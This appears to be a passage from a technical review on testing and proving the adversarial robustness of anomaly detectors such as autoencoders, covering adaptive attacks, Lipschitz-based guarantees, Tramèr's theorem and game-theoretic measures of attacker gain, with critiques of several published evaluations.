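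In the experiments by Elnawawy and colleagues, the attacker targets only the prediction model and does not know that the detector exists. Even the white-box attacks use only the prediction model's parameters. The experiments therefore measure how well the detector catches attacks aimed at another model, as do most of the image studies that followed MagNet. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that recall might fall if the attacker also tried to keep the anomaly score low.

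The threshold settings also weaken the comparison. For most of the detectors, they put the threshold at or near the middle of the training scores. This makes sense when half the training examples are simulated attacks, but the baseline used the same settings even though it trained only on normal records. A baseline with its threshold at the median would flag half of its normal training data. Only one of the five detectors, a recurrent autoencoder, scores purely by reconstruction error, and its results appear only in averages over all five, so the study gives little evidence of how much ROAST would help that kind of detector.

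Training the detector only on selected patients also didn't help against every attack. Against projected gradient descent, average recall was 0.62 with ROAST's selection and 0.65 with all patients. The training data included simulated attacks in both cases.

### Accuracy, robustness and computing cost

These defences need more computation for training, for scoring each input, or for both. Lo and colleagues measured scoring speeds on one graphics card with small colour images. The table lists these speeds with the AUROCs on handwritten digits. It includes two defences adapted from image classifiers, one that removes noise from the network's internal features and one, SOAP, that cleans each input before scoring it.

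| Defence | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.964 | 0.051 | 18,000 |
| Feature denoising with adversarial training | 0.963 | 0.366 | 6,800 |
| SOAP | 0.940 | 0.504 | 3,100 |
| APAE | 0.925 | 0.104 | 4,000 |
| PrincipaLS with adversarial training | 0.973 | 0.706 | 15,600 |

PrincipaLS is the best of the four defences on all three measures. It is fast because its PCA steps are a few small matrix multiplications, while APAE and SOAP run an optimisation for every input. Adversarial training on its own doesn't slow scoring, since it leaves the network's structure unchanged, but it makes training much slower because each step of the simulated attack takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Training with a ten-step attack therefore takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

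A change that makes a detector more robust against one attacker can also make it less robust against another. In a black-box test on digits, in which the attacker used a substitute model, adversarial training lowered the AUROC from 0.790 to 0.691. PrincipaLS scored 0.866 with adversarial training and 0.907 without it.

More recent results show similar conflicts. Yamaç and colleagues (2026) improved ordinary detection by lengthening the code, whereas PrincipaLS gets its robustness by shortening it to very few numbers. In one of ROAST's white-box tests, the precision of a nearest-neighbour detector (the share of its alarms that were genuine) fell from 0.60 to 0.39.

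ROAST can also save less time than its average 88.3% cut in training time suggests, because that figure leaves out the time spent simulating attacks. The simulations took about 1,526 seconds per patient, or about five hours for all 12 patients in the glucose data. Using the selected data then saved about 22 minutes each time the generative detector was trained, so the operator would have to train it about 14 times to make up for the five hours.

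How much scoring time matters depends on the system. A water plant that produces one set of readings a second could easily run APAE's search in time, even on much slower hardware. A network monitor that scores every packet might have to skip some to keep up, and an intruder could then get through without disguising the attack.

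## How can a claim of robustness be tested or proved?

An attack on a detector may fail because the detector is robust or because the attack was poor, so a failed attack is good evidence of robustness only if the attacker tried to beat the whole detector, including its defences. A mathematical proof can rule out every attack below a certain size, but the available proofs for reconstruction error cover only small changes to anomalies that already score well above the threshold.

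### Attacks that ignore the detector

Suppose that 100 alterations of a malicious message would each fool a classifier, and that a detector guarding the classifier catches 99 of them. The detector will catch 99% of attackers who pick an alteration at random, but none of those who first test all 100 against it, because they will use the one it misses.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested a detector against attacks that were not designed to evade it. The detector protects a neural network that classifies traffic from internet-connected devices as benign or malicious. It estimates how much each of 39 features contributed to the network's decision, and an autoencoder then reconstructs that list of contributions. A large reconstruction error suggests that someone has altered the input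 to fool the classifier. The detector flagged 45 of 10,000 unaltered inputs and at least 99% of the altered inputs from each of three standard attacks.

The paper calls its attacker white-box, but this attacker knows only the classifier. All three attacks try only to fool the classifier and ignore the autoencoder. An attacker who knew about the autoencoder could compute the same contributions and search for an input that fooled the classifier while keeping those contributions ordinary, much as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet. The experiment doesn't show whether that search would succeed.

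The data may also contain an error. The paper lists identical contributions for all 39 features under two quite different attacks, yet reports different recall for those attacks.

### Attacking the whole scoring process

In an adaptive test, the attacker optimises the final anomaly score, after every step of the defence has acted on the input. Most attacks do this by following the gradient of the score, and two kinds of step can get in the way:

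- Some detectors make random choices, such as shifting an image by a few pixels. The attacker averages the gradient over many such choices, to find a change that works for most of them.
- Some steps have no useful gradient. Rounding turns both 4.3 and 4.4 into 4, so its gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. The attacker runs the real step but uses a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient.

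Without these techniques, an attack can fail against a detector that is easy to fool.

In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) used both techniques against their own detector of defects in industrial products. They also ran a standard attack, computed against the detector without its defences. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255, and the table gives AUROCs on three image datasets.

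| Detector and attack | MVTec-AD | VisA | MPDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, clean images | 0.975 | 0.912 | 0.787 |
| Undefended, standard attack | 0.258 | 0.249 | 0.321 |
| Defended, clean images | 0.977 | 0.895 | 0.763 |
| Defended, standard attack | 0.762 | 0.618 | 0.594 |
| Defended, adaptive attack | 0.671 | 0.625 | 0.554 |

The defences clearly help, but on MVTec-AD they are less robust than the standard attack suggested. Khan and Krawczyk compare their score of 0.762 under that attack with 0.683 for PatchGuard, an earlier detector that relies on adversarial training. Under the adaptive attack their score falls to 0.671, slightly below PatchGuard's, although a stronger attack might lower PatchGuard's score too.

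On VisA, the adaptive attack did slightly less damage than the standard one. An attacker who knows more can always use the simpler attack, so the adaptive attack can't have been the strongest possible. A better test would run both attacks on every image and keep whichever result is better for the attacker. The AUROCs would then probably be lower than any in the table.

This detector compares an image with a few normal reference images, four in these tests, instead of reconstructing it. A large pretrained network turns each of the image's 1,024 patches into a list of features, and the anomaly score depends on how far the most unusual patches are from their nearest matches in the reference images. The results therefore don't show how well an autoencoder would resist such attacks, but an autoencoder could be tested the same way.

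The gradient from a nearest-match search is too unstable to guide an attack, so Khan and Krawczyk trained a small network to predict the distance and attacked that network instead. They checked that its predictions ranked patches in nearly the same order as the true distances. Without this check, an attack might have failed because the approximation was bad rather than because the detector was robust.

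### A guarantee for small changes

Failed attacks can't rule out a better one, but a limit on how much the autoencoder's output can change when its input changes can rule out successful attacks, at least those that make small changes. Let f(x) = h(g(x)) be the reconstruction of x, and suppose that changing the input by some distance never changes the reconstruction by more than K times that distance. The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant of f. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to give such guarantees, describes it as the "worst-case gain".

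The residual is r(x) = x − f(x). If an attacker adds a change δ of length at most ε, then

r(x + δ) − r(x) = δ − [f(x + δ) − f(x)]

The first term on the right has length at most ε and the second at most Kε. The residual therefore changes by at most (1 + K)ε, which means that

‖r(x + δ)‖ ≥ ‖r(x)‖ − (1 + K)ε

Suppose an anomaly has a residual of length 1.6, the threshold is 1.0 and K is 2. The attacker must shorten the residual by 0.6, and each unit of change to the input can shorten it by at most 3, so no change smaller than 0.2 can hide the anomaly, whatever method the attacker uses and however much they know.

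The formula uses the length of the residual, so a threshold τ on the mean squared error of n features has to be converted to √(nτ). For the two flow meters, the threshold of 0.04 becomes about 0.28. Readings of 5 and 8 have a residual of length 2.12, and K is 1 because replacing both readings with their average never increases a distance. The guarantee therefore covers changes up to (2.12 − 0.28)/2, or 0.92. The attacker needs a change of 1.84, which moves each reading 1.3 towards the other. The guarantee covers only half that distance because the formula allows for the reconstruction moving in the opposite direction to the input, which never happens here.

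A designer cannot make K as small as they like. If the autoencoder reconstructs two normal inputs perfectly, its outputs are exactly as far apart as the inputs, so K is at least 1. For an accurate autoencoder, this formula therefore guarantees at most half of the gap between the residual and the threshold.

In practice, K may be far larger. For a network of several layers, multiplying the layers' gains together gives a safe value. With six layers that can each triple a change, K is 729, and the guarantee in the example shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.0008. This product usually overestimates the true constant, but networks trained without a limit on K can still react very strongly to small changes in their input. Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, measured lower bounds of 27 to 1,421 on the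 gains of ordinary classifiers trained on simple two-dimensional data.

Designers who want a useful guarantee train the model to limit how much it amplifies changes in its input. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) describes a way to train variational autoencoders so that their robustness is guaranteed in advance, with bounds that depend on the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder.

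A similar argument works for classifiers, with the gap between the two highest class scores replacing the gap between residual and threshold. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses the result that the predicted class cannot change if the input changes by less than the score gap divided by the product of √2 and the Lipschitz constant. With a gap of 3 and a constant of 2, the prediction is safe from changes shorter than about 1.06.

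### The bound in EcoDefender

Jamshidi, Bellaïche and Abdul Wahab (2025), in *EcoDefender*, give a bound of the same form for a detector that monitors traffic from internet-connected devices. Its score combines an autoencoder's reconstruction error e(x) with the score s(x) of an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that can separate unusual inputs from the rest in a few splits:

F(x) = α · e(x) + (1 − α) · s(x)

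The paper gives the combined score the Lipschitz constant L_F = α·L_e + (1 − α)·L_s, where L_e and L_s are the constants of its two parts. A change of size ε could then lower the score by at most L_F·ε, so an input whose score exceeds the threshold by more than that would still be flagged.

But an isolation forest has no finite Lipschitz constant. If a tree splits the data at 3, inputs of 2.999 and 3.001 go down different branches and can get quite different scores. Moving the inputs closer together doesn't shrink that difference, so no constant is large enough. The formula also treats α as fixed, although EcoDefender computes it separately for each input with a small neural network.

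The bound could hold for the reconstruction error alone, but only within a limited range of inputs, because a squared error becomes steeper as the residual grows. The bound as it stands is not a guarantee for the combined score.

### Inputs that the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee covers only anomalies that start with a high residual, which the detector would already catch. It does not cover inputs that are far from the training data but that the autoencoder already reconstructs well, such as the flow meters' reading of 50 litres a second. EcoDefender could have this problem too, because its autoencoder encodes eight features as eight numbers and so has no bottleneck to stop it from copying unfamiliar inputs.

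A limit on the length of the change may also not match what an attacker can do. In the water-system experiments, an intruder who controlled a sensor could report any value in the sensor's normal range, which may be a very large change to one feature. The guarantee applies only to the version of the detector it was computed for. Retraining changes both K and the residuals, so the guarantee offers no protection against poisoning.

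Béthune and colleagues avoid the problem of distant inputs by learning a different score. Their network estimates how far an input is from the edge of the normal data, with positive values inside and negative values outside. The network's Lipschitz constant is 1 by design. For the flow meters, normal readings end at about 6, so an exact score of this kind would place the reading of 50 about 62 units outside the normal data. An attacker would have to move it at least that far to make it look normal.

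This also gives a guaranteed minimum for the AUROC. A change of length ε can lower a normal input's score or raise an anomaly's score by at most ε, so any correctly ordered pair whose scores differ by more than 2ε stays correctly ordered. The fraction of such pairs is the guaranteed minimum for attacks of that size, and calculating it doesn't require running an attack. The table shows the averages with each class in turn as the normal one.

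| Length of the change | Handwritten digits | Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.955 | 0.574 |
| 8/255 | 0.932 | 0.531 |
| 16/255 | 0.899 | 0.488 |
| 36/255 | 0.784 | 0.384 |
| 72/255 | 0.575 | 0.225 |

These budgets are small. They limit the length of the whole change rather than the change to each pixel, and 72/255 is about 0.28, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet changed digits by 2.25 on average. The guarantee also varies greatly with the digit treated as normal. At 72/255 it was 0.962 for 0s and 0.141 for 2s.

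The detector was weak on photographs even without an attack, scoring barely above 0.55 when Béthune and colleagues trained it on pictures of cats and tested it on dogs. They point out that distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how different two pictures are. A guarantee based on that distance can therefore be mathematically correct but of little use.

### Checking a claim against what classifiers can do

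Readers can sometimes tell that a claim is implausible without running an attack. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considers a classifier that may refuse to answer when it suspects tampering. He calls it robust on an input, up to distance ε, if it classifies the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either refuses to answer or classifies it correctly. He proves that anyone with such a classifier can build one that never refuses and is equally robust up to ε/2.

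The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on the input. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier returns the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches within a distance of ε/2 for any input that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that one.

Suppose the detector is robust up to a distance of 4, meaning that it never accepts and mislabels an input within 4 of the original image. An attacker alters the image by 2, and the search looks for an input that the detector accepts within 2 of the altered image. It always finds one, because the original is within that range and the detector accepts it. Any input it finds is at most 2 + 2 = 4 from the original, so its label must be correct.

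Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust up to ε if it rejects any input that has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2. The option to reject inputs therefore at most doubles the size of attack that a system can withstand, if computing time doesn't matter.

Tramèr used his theorem to check the results of 14 published detectors. The results for one of them implied 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of length 2.9. By the theorem, that detector could be turned into a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of length 1.45, while the best known classifier in 2021 reached 30%. Twelve of the 14 results implied a classifier far better than any that existed, mainly because most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they held for all attacks.

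One detector's reported robustness was implausibly high, even though it had been tested with an adaptive attack. It reportedly missed at most 5% of altered digits when the attacker could make changes of length 8.9. That is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so the attacker could have replaced one digit with another. The attack used in the test must have been much weaker than the strongest possible one.

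The theorem applies only to a true distance, in which the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour. The size of a sticker placed on an image, for example, doesn't qualify. The search in step 2 would also take an impractical amount of computation for a neural network, so a detector could be as good as claimed without giving anyone a usable classifier. Tramèr replies that a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does, and his construction needs no extra data. This makes the 12 claims implausible but doesn't disprove them.

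The same check applies to the results of Sharma and colleagues. Their detector's rates of false alarms and missed attacks add up to at most 1.4%. If that held for every attack within some budget, there would be a classifier whose error rate under any attack within half that budget was at most 1.4 percentage points above its ordinary error rate. The results don't support that conclusion, because they come from only three attacks, which were not designed to evade the detector.

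The check works only for detectors that protect a classifier, as MagNet does. In a water plant, the anomaly detector is itself the classifier, so the theorem provides no independent standard for judging it.

### What can an informed attacker still gain?

Recall and AUROC treat all missed anomalies as equal, but an attacker who steals a gigabyte unnoticed has done more harm than one who steals a kilobyte. Petrova, Horak and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection*, therefore treat detection as a game. An action is worth R to the attacker if it goes unnoticed. If the detector flags it with probability ρ, the attacker expects to gain

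(1 − ρ) · R

The attacker knows the detector and chooses the action with the highest expected gain, which measures how exploitable the detector is. The defender looks for the detector that minimizes this gain without exceeding a fixed false-alarm rate.

If the defender can see exactly what the attacker did, the best detector flags an action worth R to the attacker with probability 1 − V/R, or never if R is less than V. This keeps the attacker's expected gain to at most V. With V = 50, the detector flags an action worth 100 half of the time and an action worth 200 three-quarters of the time. The expected gain is 50 in both cases, so the attacker gets no advantage from choosing the more valuable action. Lowering V means flagging more often, so the false-alarm limit determines how low V can go.

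The defender usually sees the attacker's activity mixed with that of legitimate users. For this case, Petrova and colleagues trained a neural network by repeatedly finding the best attack against it and adjusting the network to flag that attack, with a penalty for too many false alarms.

They tested it on 20,000 real queries to the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. An intruder can smuggle data out of a network by hiding it in the names that an infected computer looks up. The attacker's reward represented the amount of data hidden in 20 seconds of queries, and the target false-alarm rate was 5%. The chance of detection in the table can be calculated from the other two figures.

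| Detector | Value of the best attack if unnoticed | Chance of detection | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the attacker | 146.69 | 60% | 58.75 |
| PCA | 167.17 | 49% | 85.83 |
| Isolation forest | 217.94 | 60% | 86.74 |
| Nearest neighbours | 188.22 | 54% | 87.38 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 231.61 | 43% | 131.00 |

The attacker's expected gain is almost 50% higher against the isolation forest than against the trained detector, because the best attack against the isolation forest moves more data. Recall alone doesn't show this difference, since each detector would catch the best attack against it about 60% of the time.

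The expected gains are estimates from 30,000 sampled actions, so a more thorough attacker might do better against any of these detectors. Petrova and colleagues also assume that the attacker can produce any combination of the three features they used, which may not be possible with real queries. None of the detectors was an autoencoder, but the same calculation would work for one.

### What a sound evaluation reports

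An evaluation should state which parts of the system the attacker knew and which parts the attack took into account. Calling the attack "white-box" is not enough, as Sharma and colleagues' use of the term shows. If researchers run several attacks, they should report the worst result for each input rather than a separate average for each attack.

A test should permit only changes that a real attacker could make. Jamshidi and colleagues describe testing with smoothed packet rates and padded durations, both plausible changes for an intruder to make. A worst-case test would also choose the amounts of smoothing and padding that lower the anomaly score most. The size of the attacker's budget also affects the result. Khan and Krawczyk list an AUROC of 0.751 for COBRA, another adversarially trained detector, beside their own 0.762, but COBRA's attacker had only a quarter of the budget.

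An evaluation should report the false-alarm rate alongside the recall, both measured at the threshold the operator would use. Tramèr could not check detectors whose papers gave only an AUROC, because an AUROC doesn't show how many attacks get through at any particular threshold. The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how common attacks are. In each of Sharma and colleagues' tests, half of the inputs were altered, and more than 99% of the alarms were genuine. If only one input in 10,000 were altered, the same detector would raise about 45 false alarms for each genuine one.

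Finally, the evaluation should measure the harm the attack caused. For a water plant, this could be how much water overflowed before the first alarm, and for a network, how much data left it. An attack that sets off an alarm only after the tank has overflowed has succeeded, even if the detector's recall is high.
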